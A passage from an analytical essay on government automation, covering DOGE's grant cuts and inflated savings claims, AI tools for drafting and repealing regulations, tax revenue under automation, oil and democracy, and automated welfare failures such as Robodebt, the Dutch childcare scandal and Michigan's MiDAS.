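The ruling came 13 months after the terminations. McMahon had suspended them in the summer of 2025, but she believed that only another court could order the agency to pay. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government at first produced only 23 documents from the agency. She had to order it to hand over DOGE's material as well. The government appealed in July 2026. The grant holders had the support of scholarly associations and lawyers, which people refused a small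 benefit seldom have.

The savings are also in doubt. DOGE claimed on its website to have saved $110 billion by ending contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found too little information to verify how DOGE had calculated 96% of the grant savings. DOGE also counted $1.7 billion in savings from a military health contract that nobody had ended or reduced. In all, agencies never made the cuts behind $27.4 billion of the claimed savings, according to ABC7 New York's report on the audit, *DOGE’s claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated*.

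Even when an agency does terminate a contract, it can save less than the contract's face value. In a separate audit of the Department of Homeland Security, reported by FedScoop, GAO described a partly terminated contract to which the department had already committed nearly $167 million. The department then spent more than $48 million on continuing work. None of this measures the savings from AI itself. Measuring those would require comparing the tools' reviews with what staff would have done in the same time.

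DOGE's temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, although the order that created it didn't abolish the wider DOGE office. Some of DOGE's methods have become routine elsewhere. FedScoop found that the Administration for Children and Families, which funds services for poor families, uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on DEI. Ueland, the OMB official, has suggested using AI more widely to check that agencies follow presidential intent.

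Such tools could shorten the chain of delegation between a president and an agency's staff. Supporters can reasonably call that democratic, since voters choose the president. But voters also choose Congress, and the law Congress passed to create the National Endowment for the Humanities lists work on the culture of minority and tribal communities among the agency's purposes. A tool that compares grants only with the president's orders would make the agency more obedient to the president and less obedient to Congress.

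### Humphrey

In January 2025 the British government announced its own set of tools, called Humphrey after the senior civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. The tools help officials with office work rather than deciding cases. They included Redbox, for drafting and summarising documents; Minute, for taking notes of meetings; Lex, for searching the law; Parlex, for searching past parliamentary debates to see how MPs might respond to a proposal; and Consult, for sorting the public's responses to consultations.

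When ministers launched Humphrey, they cited an estimate that digitising public services could save £45 billion a year. That estimate covered the whole public sector and many kinds of technology, so it is almost no guide to what Humphrey would save. The government also calculated that sorting consultation responses by hand took officials about 75,000 days a year and cost £20 million. Consult could save at most that amount, and only if officials no longer had to read the responses or check the results.

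The best measurements from that period concern a different product, Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software. In a trial with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, participants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. In the Department for Business and Trade's own trial, over roughly the same months, staff also reported saving time on some tasks, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that this had made the department more productive. People's estimates of their own time savings are unreliable, and minutes saved on an email don't necessarily lead to a quicker decision for a claimant.

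### Announcements in Abu Dhabi and Tirana

Some governments have announced much more ambitious plans. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates, said it would become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. It set aside 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, and planned to automate all its processes and introduce more than 200 AI systems. Later that year it presented a new feature in TAMM, its public services app, meant to renew licences and pay bills without waiting for the user to start each transaction.

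Paying a bill automatically is useful but involves little official judgement. To show that agents were doing more than this in running public services, Abu Dhabi would have to publish how many applications they granted or refused without an official, and how often people successfully challenged those decisions. A count of 200 systems would have the same weakness as the American inventory. The budget and the deadline are better evidence of what the government intends than of what it has automated.

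In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had been a virtual assistant on the government's online portal since January of that year, helping people find services and obtain documents.

The new title gave the assistant little legal authority. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and Rama said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step. So at the time of the announcement, Albania had a working assistant but only a plan for automated procurement. If the plan went ahead, the people who set the criteria and maintained the software would gain influence over tenders. They could be corrupt too, though published criteria would make some kinds of favouritism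 easier to detect.

### Drafting laws and rules

Changing a rule can affect far more people than deciding one case. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on slides describing a DOGE tool for finding federal regulations to repeal. According to the slides, the tool would identify which of about 200,000 regulations the law didn't require, and DOGE expected that the government could eliminate about half of the 200,000. Agency staff would review the tool's suggestions, and the tool would then help draft the legal documents for the repeals.

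According to the slides, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. A department employee told the newspaper that the tool had sometimes misread the law and wrongly flagged regulations as going beyond it. The White House said it had not approved any single plan. The target of 100,000 is therefore evidence of what DOGE wanted, and the housing department's review shows only that one agency had tried the first stage.

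It can be hard to decide whether a statute requires a regulation. A law may tell an agency to keep a workplace "safe" without mentioning ladders. The law doesn't strictly require a rule about ladders, but repealing that rule without a replacement might leave the agency in breach of its duty. A tool that looks for an explicit requirement would tend to mark such rules for repeal, and a lawyer with a thousand sections to review in two weeks would have little time to question the results.

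The Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write new rules. Jesse Coburn reported in *Government by AI?* (January 2026) that officials had shown staff how Google's Gemini could draft a rule in minutes, and that the department had already used it to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department aimed to have a draft ready for White House review within 30 days. A presenter suggested that Gemini could do most of the writing and staff could check it. The department's top lawyer told colleagues that a rule had to be only "good enough", not perfect.

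Whether that is alarming depends on what staff do with the draft. Much of a proposed rule is background and standard wording, which a model can probably write well enough for an expert to correct. The risk is greater in the sentences that set a limit or explain why the agency rejected an alternative. Officials often discover flaws in their reasoning when they write those sentences themselves, and may never notice the flaws if they only proofread.

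After drafting a rule, an American agency has to publish the proposal, invite and consider comments, and explain the final version for most rules. Repealing a rule normally requires the same steps. A court can cancel a rule if the agency ignored an important problem or gave reasons that the evidence doesn't support, so publishing a justification that a model invented would be legally risky.

These duties don't require any particular person to read the proposal or the comments. An agency could use one model to draft the proposal, another to summarise the comments and a third to write the replies, and an official could sign the result after reading only a short briefing. The law also allows an agency to skip consultation for "good cause", for instance in an emergency. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use this exception to repeal regulations that they considered unlawful under recent Supreme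 Court decisions. If an agency used a tool to identify such regulations and then skipped the comments, the public would lose its best chance to point out a misreading before the repeal took effect, though anyone harmed could still sue afterwards.

The UAE plans to go further. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a database linking federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and data on public services. AI would use this database to track the effects of laws and suggest amendments, which the government expected to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Such a system could help most legislatures by detecting laws that contradict each other, or clauses that courts repeatedly interpret in ways the drafters didn't intend.

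Who approves the software's suggestions would matter more than the speed. In the UAE, voters choose only half the members of the Federal National Council, which can advise on laws but can't block them. The cabinet and the rulers therefore decide whether to accept an amendment, and they have little obligation to explain their choice to voters. A parliament that used the same software could debate each amendment in public, though that would use up much of the time saved.

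Elected legislatures have experimented with language models too, usually on a smaller scale. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed the law, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The other councillors could read the text before voting, but they didn't know to check it for the mistakes that language models tend to make. In 2025 the US House of Representatives announced that it would provide Copilot to its staff, who draft letters and summaries as well as legislation.

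Legislatures usually have no general legal duty to give reasons for a law, so courts are less able to catch careless drafting in a law than in an agency rule. Committees, opposing parties and the public have to catch it instead, and they need time to read the bill. If AI let legislatures draft five times as many bills but members had no more time to read them, each bill would get less scrutiny, even if the drafting were excellent.

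### What slows automation down

Law is the most obvious limit. An agency needs legal authority for what it does, and McMahon reversed the NEH terminations partly because DOGE lacked it. Other laws slow even uncontroversial projects. An agency that wants to improve a system by surveying its users may need OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and approval can take six to nine months. Officials approve software's security on the assumption that it will change little afterward, so a major update can require another assessment. Some of these delays serve a purpose, since an update might also change who receives a benefit.

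Old computer systems are harder to overcome. The Public Accounts Committee reported that about 28% of the British central government's systems in 2024 were "legacy" technology, roughly meaning outdated and hard to maintain. A model can't check a claim against a record that another department keeps in an incompatible format, or that nobody has updated. A country that bought the software behind Estonia's automatic family benefits, but lacked Estonia's registers, would first have to clean up its data, which takes years and gives ministers few results to announce.

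Budgets and purchasing rules were designed for technology that changed more slowly. American agencies begin planning a budget about a year and a half before the financial year starts, so they have to guess what AI will do and cost by then. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) reports that officials found it hard to understand the costs and to find technical experts who could judge suppliers' proposals. The agencies also didn't regularly collect or share what they had learned from earlier purchases. They still depend heavily on suppliers. Contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in full use for which the inventory records a developer.

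The shortage of skilled staff makes most of these problems worse. Brookings found that under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the American government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The Biden administration tried to recruit several hundred specialists, but new employees are the easiest to dismiss, and it's unclear how many kept their jobs through the cuts of 2025. In one IRS research group, 63 people who had worked on AI at least part of the time left that year. The IRS still plans to expand its use of AI, but its officials told GAO that they hadn't identified the skills they would need.

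Staff cuts can therefore give managers more reason to automate, because they have fewer caseworkers, but the loss of engineers and experienced officials makes it harder to build a system that works or to notice when one doesn't. A reckless agency can still automate quickly. Lavingia built a contract-review tool in two days, largely because nobody required him to test it against the judgement of people who knew what the contracts were for.

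## Whether the source of revenue decides whom a government serves

Automation has hardly changed where governments get their money, though it has changed how some agencies work. According to the European Commission (2026), taxes on labour (including social contributions) supplied 51.5% of the European Union's tax revenue in 2024, while consumption taxes supplied 26.8% and capital taxes 21.6%. The Commission put labour's 2023 share at 51.1%, so European governments became slightly more dependent on workers, mostly because salaries rose and employment was strong.

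Sweden and Denmark each got about 57% of their revenue from taxes on labour in 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, while Croatia and Bulgaria got more from taxes on consumption than from any other source. Capital taxes were not the main source in any EU member state.

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) covers more countries but classifies revenue by type of tax, which is a rougher guide to who pays. These are shares of total tax revenue in 2023:

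| | Personal income tax and social contributions | Consumption taxes | Corporate and property taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 64.8% | 26.7% | 8.5% |
| United States | 63.5% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| United Kingdom | 49.3% | 30.2% | 20.2% |
| Ireland | 46.7% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Norway | 45.2% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| OECD average | 49.2% | 31.3% | 17.0% |

Personal income tax also falls on dividends, rents and the earnings of the self-employed. The OECD (2025) separated these sources from wages for 29 countries and found that employees' wages contributed the most income tax in all of them. In most, though, the wage share had fallen since 2011, while the shares from capital and self-employment had grown.

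The European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026) says that governments looking for money turn to labour taxes because they can raise them without "prohibitive political costs". This slightly weakens the view that paying taxes gives citizens leverage, since taxing workers would probably be harder for politicians if workers had a great deal of it. Workers may accept the taxes because they get something in return, but revenue figures can't show whether that is the reason.

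### What automation does to the budget

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, start from a budget equation. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

*d* = *s* − *aL* − *k*(1 − *L*) − *c*(1 − *s*) − *r*

All amounts are shares of value added, which is roughly national income. The deficit before interest payments is *d*, and *s* is spending on public services such as schools and hospitals. *L* is the labour share, so *aL* is revenue from taxing labour at rate *a*, and *k*(1 − *L*) is revenue from taxing capital at rate *k*. The consumption tax, *c*, applies only to what people buy privately. The remaining term, *r*, is all other taxes minus all other spending, including pensions and cash benefits.

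Suppose a country taxes labour income at 40% and capital income at 20%, and labour receives 60% of national income. Labour taxes then raise 24% of national income and capital taxes raise 8%, for a total of 32%. If labour's share falls to 55%, the two taxes raise 22% and 9%, for a total of 31%. Revenue has fallen by one percentage point of national income without any change in tax rates.

A government whose revenue falls from 32% to 31% of national income hasn't necessarily become poorer. If the economy grew by 12% in the meantime, the government collects about 8% more money than before. It faces a shortfall only if its spending keeps up with the economy. It could also close the gap by raising the capital tax from 20% to a little over 22%. Even if the labour share fell to 20%, a capital tax of 30% would bring revenue back to 32% of income, provided the capital stayed in the country and the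 government could find it.

Bastani and colleagues put figures for the 27 EU countries into their model, with labour taxed at 37% and capital at just under 20%. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and another 2.5% in public services. What happens to the deficit depends on what the government does about services:

- If public services grow as people demand, the deficit rises by 0.87 points while output grows by 12%. Nearly all of the rise comes from income shifting to capital. Public services also become relatively more expensive, because they use a lot of labour and wages go up, but this adds less than 0.1 points.
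- If the government provides exactly the same services as before, the deficit falls by 1.54 points and output grows by 14%. Private consumption grows by 17%, so people have more to spend in the shops but no more teachers or operations.

Between these cases, services could grow by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, while people would want them to grow by 11.3%. The rise in the first case ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, mainly because Slovakia taxes labour much more heavily than capital.

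Automating public services faster doesn't necessarily reduce the deficit. When Bastani and colleagues let public services automate as quickly as the private sector, the deficit in the first case rises by 0.92 points, compared with 0.83 if they don't automate at all. Services become cheaper to provide, but all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes lightly, and people in a richer country want more services. An agency could therefore save money by automating while the government's overall budget got slightly worse.

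Slower growth in cash benefits could make up the difference. These results assume that benefits grow as fast as the economy. If benefits rose only in line with wages, spending on them would fall by about 1.5 points, more than enough to cover the 0.87-point gap. Pensioners and disabled claimants would then receive a smaller share of a richer country's income. An existing indexation rule could produce this result without any minister announcing a cut.

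Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone who loses work to a machine finds other work, which they say probably makes their estimates too low. They also assume that firms can get as much capital as they want, in which case wages rise by 2.8%. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages fall by 9 to 10%. The deficit then rises by 0.47 points if services follow demand and falls by 0.34 points if they don't.

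These results don't support the claim that governments will abandon citizens who pay less tax. The deficit grows in the scenario where the government gives people the services they want. A government entirely loyal to its voters would face the same pressure, and could respond by taxing capital more, charging fees or spending less elsewhere. We can't tell from the budget equation whether politicians will care less about people who bring in less money.

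### Which taxes would still work

A fall of five points in the labour share is small compared with the change *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, and examine which taxes a government could still use during the transition to such machines.

Revenue from labour taxes falls first. In their model, the most a government can collect from labour, as a share of output, is *L* / (1 + *eL*), where *L* is labour's share of output and *e* measures how much less people work when taxes on their work rise. If *e* is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, the limit is 46% of output. If the labour share falls to 10%, the limit is under 10%, and the government would have to tax wages at about 95% to reach it.

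Consumption taxes would then become the main source of revenue. They tax both wages and existing wealth when people spend them, and unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, they don't discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could raise all its present revenue with a consumption tax of about 37.5% and no other taxes. Tax evasion and people's ability to do things for themselves instead of buying them would limit how high the rate could go.

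Even a consumption tax would raise little if AI systems, or a few owners who already had all they wanted, reinvested nearly everything the machines earned. The government would then have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. Less convenient assumptions about people's preferences raise it to about 11%, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

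Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents at every stage. Rents are returns above what an investor needs in order to invest at all, such as income from land and monopoly profits. They are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risk that happened to pay off.

A consumption tax could keep ordinary people paying tax long after they had stopped earning. Suppose the state pays a woman £1,000 a month and she spends all of it. If the tax adds 37.5% to pre-tax prices, about £273 goes back to the government. But the government is only recovering part of its own payment, and would lose nothing by making the payment smaller. She therefore has no influence as a taxpayer if that influence comes from the government's need for money, though she might keep some if it comes from taxpayers feeling entitled to complain.

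### Oil and democracy

Oil-dependent states provide the most evidence on whether a government's need for its citizens' money matters. Ross compared states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil was associated with less democracy. But oil states may differ from other states in many ways besides oil, such as having different colonial histories or weaker institutions to begin with. Weak institutions may also cause oil dependence, since a government that struggles to collect taxes may pump more oil because it has few other ways to raise money.

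Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to get round this by following countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil, gas or minerals. This removes the effect of any constant difference between countries, such as geography. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries more authoritarian, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

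The two methods can give different answers even when both calculations are correct. Suppose a monarchy scores 10 out of 100 for democracy when it discovers oil in 1950, and still scores 10 fifty years later. Compared with its own past, it hasn't changed, so oil appears harmless. But if similar neighbours without oil rose from 10 to 60 over the same years, oil may have prevented a gain of 50 points. That conclusion depends on the neighbours really being similar, an assumption that following one country over time was supposed to avoid. Haber and Menaldo knew this, and they also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region.

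Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They accept that oil may have done no harm before the 1970s, but find that since about 1980 it has clearly made transitions to democracy less likely. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry and began to collect the money themselves. An analysis that assumes one constant effect over 200 years would average the later harm with a long earlier period without any.

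This reply is fairly persuasive because it explains both when the effect should appear and why the earlier study missed it. It doesn't settle the argument, though, because much else changed around 1980, including a wave of democratisation that did not reach much of the Middle East, for reasons that may have little to do with oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect, which is another reason for caution.

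Even the strongest version of Ross's argument is only indirectly relevant to a rich democracy that automates its economy. Scholars mainly dispute whether oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic, and their studies offer much less evidence that oil revenue turns established democracies into autocracies. The usual democracy scores measure elections and limits on leaders' power, so a government could keep its score while becoming less and less responsive to what its citizens wanted, and none of these studies would detect the change.

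### Whether paying tax makes people demand more

Field experiments can test part of the argument more directly. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Laura Paler (2013) studied more than 1,800 people in Blora, a district of Java in Indonesia. During a public awareness campaign, she randomly assigned them to information and exercises that presented the district's money as either taxes or a windfall. She separately varied how much information they received about government spending. People in the tax group did more to monitor the budget and were more willing to act against the incumbent government. But the difference shrank when people received better information about spending, which suggests that they also objected to the misuse of windfall money.

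*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studies actual taxation in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors to register properties and ask for a property tax, and Weigel randomised which of 356 neighbourhoods they visited. Most residents had never paid a formal tax before. The campaign raised the share who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also raised the share who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government by about five percentage points, or 31%, even though taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

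Fewer than one in eight people in the visited neighbourhoods paid the tax. If the whole effect on participation came from them, their participation would have had to rise by more than 40 percentage points. It seems likelier that the visits also affected some people who didn't pay, who may have concluded that the government could now get something done and so was worth talking to. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods did come to believe that the government had more revenue and a greater duty to provide services.

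Other experiments found no such difference, including those in *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda* (2019), by Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues. People may regard oil money as theirs too.

The experiments suggest that introducing a tax can make people more active, at least where they have had little contact with the state. They don't show that abolishing a tax makes people passive, and they measured only citizens' behavior. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends more on how governments respond, which is hard to test because an experiment can't easily remove a government's need for revenue.

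### Norway and Alaska

People who think elections protect citizens wherever a government gets its revenue often cite Norway. Norway had parliamentary government from the 1880s and gave women the vote in 1913, more than fifty years before it found oil in the North Sea in 1969. The state saves its oil revenue in a fund and, under a rule adopted in 2001, aims to spend only the fund's expected return over time.

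Norway is a weaker test than it looks, however, because Norwegians still pay a lot of tax. The OECD's figures imply that personal income tax and social contributions came to about 19% of Norway's GDP in 2023, compared with 17% in the average member country and 16% in the United States. Norway has oil revenue on top of ordinary taxation, whereas the pessimists worry about revenue that replaces taxation. Norway does show that a government with a large independent income can keep taxing its citizens and serving them well.

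Oil companies found Alaska's huge Prudhoe Bay field in 1968, nine years after statehood. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put part of the oil revenue into a Permanent Fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no general sales tax. Since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings.

Alaskans remained politically engaged after the state stopped taxing their incomes. In 1999 the government asked them whether it could spend some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings on public services, and more than four in five voters said no. For years afterwards, politicians were very reluctant to cut the dividend that the fund pays residents.

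Then oil prices fell. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, so people received $1,022 each instead of roughly twice that. A state senator sued, but Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend depended on the yearly budget like any other spending. The state senate rejected a new income tax that year. A cut of $1,000 a person hurts a poor family far more than a rich one, while an income tax would have cost the rich more. The poorest Alaskans lost out despite having as many votes as anyone else, though many voters also disliked the idea of an income tax.

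Both places already had voters, courts and parties to fight over the money when it arrived, so neither shows what would happen if a country built its institutions afterward. Alaskans also pay federal taxes and have the protection of the federal constitution, so their state government was never free to do as it liked.

### How AI revenue differs from oil

An oil company can threaten to stop drilling, but it can't move the oil to a country with lower taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes AI as intangible, mobile and embedded in many different services. An AI company can move its computing abroad or record its profits there. Tax officials can count barrels of oil, but to tax AI they would have to decide whether the electricity used by a search engine counts as AI, since the search results may later help train a model.

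The leading AI companies are based in a few countries, above all the United States and China. To see what this could mean for other countries, Bastani and colleagues assume in their EU model that foreigners own all the capital that automation adds. If each country taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points, whether or not public services grow. If countries can tax capital where it operates, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 when they stay fixed. In this case, the right to tax foreign owners therefore affects the deficit more than whether public services grow.

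Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect autocrats only in the 1970s, when governments took the profits from foreign companies. If they are right, a government that can't tax AI profits would resemble an oil state of the 1950s. The pessimists' argument that governments could stop needing their citizens applies best to a government that hosts the leading AI companies and can tax or seize what they make. Even that government could come to depend on the companies, as Ireland already does to some extent. Ireland got 21.5% of its tax revenue from corporate taxes in 2023, nearly twice the OECD average, and much of that came from multinationals that could move elsewhere.

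American politicians have begun to propose ways to collect the money. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, collected in shares, and use the shares to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure that technology companies would pay into. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A federal tax would be easier to pass than most AI regulation, because Congress can approve budget measures by a simple majority.

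A public fund would leave the income under the government's control. If a legislature had to approve the fund's payments every year, citizens could see them cut, as Alaskans did in 2016. Korinek and Lockwood also mention Universal Basic Capital, which would spread ownership of AI companies among the population. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, although a government could still tax the dividends, and poorer people might sell their shares early.

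## What happened when automated welfare decisions went wrong

Benefit claimants have little revenue or labour to withhold, so they depend mainly on appeals, publicity and votes when an agency's software treats them wrongly. Official inquiries into three large failures, in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, were detailed enough to show who noticed the error and how long it took to stop it.

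### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) had long compared the earnings that benefit claimants declared with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. The department treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the claimants and, if necessary, asked employers for details.

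In 2015 the government began to replace most of this work with a scheme later known as Robodebt. It planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme describes the process in an overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023):

1. Software compared the pay that an employer had reported for the year with what the claimant had declared.
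2. If the two differed, DHS sent the claimant a letter asking for an explanation online.
3. If the claimant didn't reply, couldn't disprove the employer's figure or simply confirmed it, the software divided the pay evenly among the fortnights in the employment period. Employers often gave the whole year as that period.
4. Wherever the averaged pay was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. DHS then demanded the money back, often with a 10% penalty.

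By late 2016 DHS was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

The law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, $26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, reduced by 60 cents for every dollar over $100 that she earns in that fortnight. She correctly receives the full $600 each fortnight.

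Averaging spreads her $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, or $1,000 in each. On that income she would lose 60% of everything above $100, or $540, leaving $60 of her $600 benefit. The software therefore records an overpayment of $540 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit, a false debt of $7,020. A 10% penalty raises it to $7,722, nearly all of the $7,800 she received.

Her employer's figure is correct, and so is everything she told the department. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady pay, and many claimants' pay varies. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, gives the example on Austaxpolicy of students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. DHS's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from manual calculations, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary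 of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but the department knew that its method rarely gave the right figure.

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that legislation. The proposal to cabinet in March 2015 left averaging out and said, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. Officials had hidden the main policy choice from most of the ministers who approved it, so the chain of delegation had failed before any software was running.

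In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her managers that the process couldn't gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. By January 2017 the press was reporting many plainly wrong debts, and the main association of welfare charities had explained the averaging error to the minister. The government defended the scheme until November 2019, almost five years after the lawyers' advice. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.75 billion.

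### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved much less automation. Working parents received an advance allowance for most of their childcare costs and had to pay the rest themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax administration often reclaimed the entire year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the allowance was €10,000, and a mother could prove payment of only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. The tax administration could demand all €10,000 back because of the missing €500. Reducing her allowance in proportion would have cost her about €417.

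Officials applied this rule, and the highest administrative court upheld it for years. From 2013 a self-learning statistical model scored applications by their risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 study of the model found that officials were not told why an application had scored high. Other families came under suspicion without the model, when investigators stopped payments to parents who used a particular childminding agency.

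Parents and their lawyers began to complain about one such investigation in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax administration, wrote that the administration had treated those parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. The national ombudsman publicly reached a similar conclusion that August. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then worked for years to make the facts public, as did two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. In October 2019 the court abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law.

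The following year the data protection authority ruled that the tax administration's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned a month later. The government has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. Ranchordas (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, observes that in this case and Robodebt the authorities treated thousands of people who had never intended fraud as potential fraudsters.

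### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud and impose penalties. In most cases, no official took part in the decision.

Much of the trouble in Michigan came from another form of averaging, which spread a claimant's wages evenly over a quarter. If a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost his job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the other eight, he would seem to have earned $500 in each of those eight weeks. Averaging, which had given Australians false debts, could therefore also make honest claimants look like liars. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes to this practice 72% of the findings the agency had reversed by then in cases with some staff involvement. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed it.

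*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the final review covered the cases of 49,910 people. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved. Together, these make about 44,000 wrong findings of fraud, and the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

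Some higher error rates come from narrower groups of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had found 93% of an early batch to be wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92%, but only for appeals, which tend to be the stronger cases. Not every reversal means that the person owed nothing. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. This is the agency's judgement of its own mistakes, and the earlier finding about averaging gives some reason to doubt it, since averaged wages don't prove an overpayment either.

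Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015. A local television station also ran a series of reports on innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, 22 months after it started. Checking the old decisions took two more years, and the state settled a class action for $20 million only in 2022.

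### Simple rules and statistical models

| | Main source of the error | People | First clear warning | End of the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule in software | About 381,000 received refunds | Government lawyers, late 2014 | November 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Legal rule applied by officials, with a statistical model choosing some of the people to check | About 40,000 recognised victims | Parents and lawyers, 2014 | October 2019 |
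| MiDAS | Fixed rules in software, including averaging | 49,910 in the review | Lawsuit and press, 2015 | August 2015 |

The two worst software errors occurred in calculations no more advanced than division, so a law or inventory that covered only "AI" could easily leave out another system like Robodebt. The Dutch model was discriminatory, but even a fair model would have sent some families to officials who reclaimed €10,000 over a missing €500.

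The gap for MiDAS is short partly because of which objections were recorded. Claimants must have been objecting to false accusations from late 2013, long before anyone sued, so the 22 months between the system's start and stop are a better measure of the delay.

### How the burden of proof moved to claimants

An agency that says someone owes it money normally has to show that the debt exists. Under Australia's old procedure, an officer checked the file and could use legal powers to get the details from an employer. Robodebt gave this work to the claimant. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a reversal of the onus of proof. If claimants couldn't show that the averaged income figure was wrong, the department treated it as right.

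That was often impossible. DHS asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. People who had moved house might never see the letter. The designers had left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letter to push people online. Many claimants logged on and confirmed their annual pay, which was accurate, without any warning that the software would average it.

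This saved the department money. An officer might have needed an hour to get a weekly breakdown from an employer, while a claimant without the officer's legal powers could spend days trying and fail. DHS had evidence that many people wouldn't manage it, since about 60% of the claimants it contacted in its 2015 pilots didn't respond. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme, or 99,404 claimants, had debts based on averaging.

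Michigan's procedure had a similar weakness. The state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud, so they couldn't appeal in time. If an agency counts every uncontested decision as correct, bad notices will make its decisions look more accurate than they are.

### Which correction worked first

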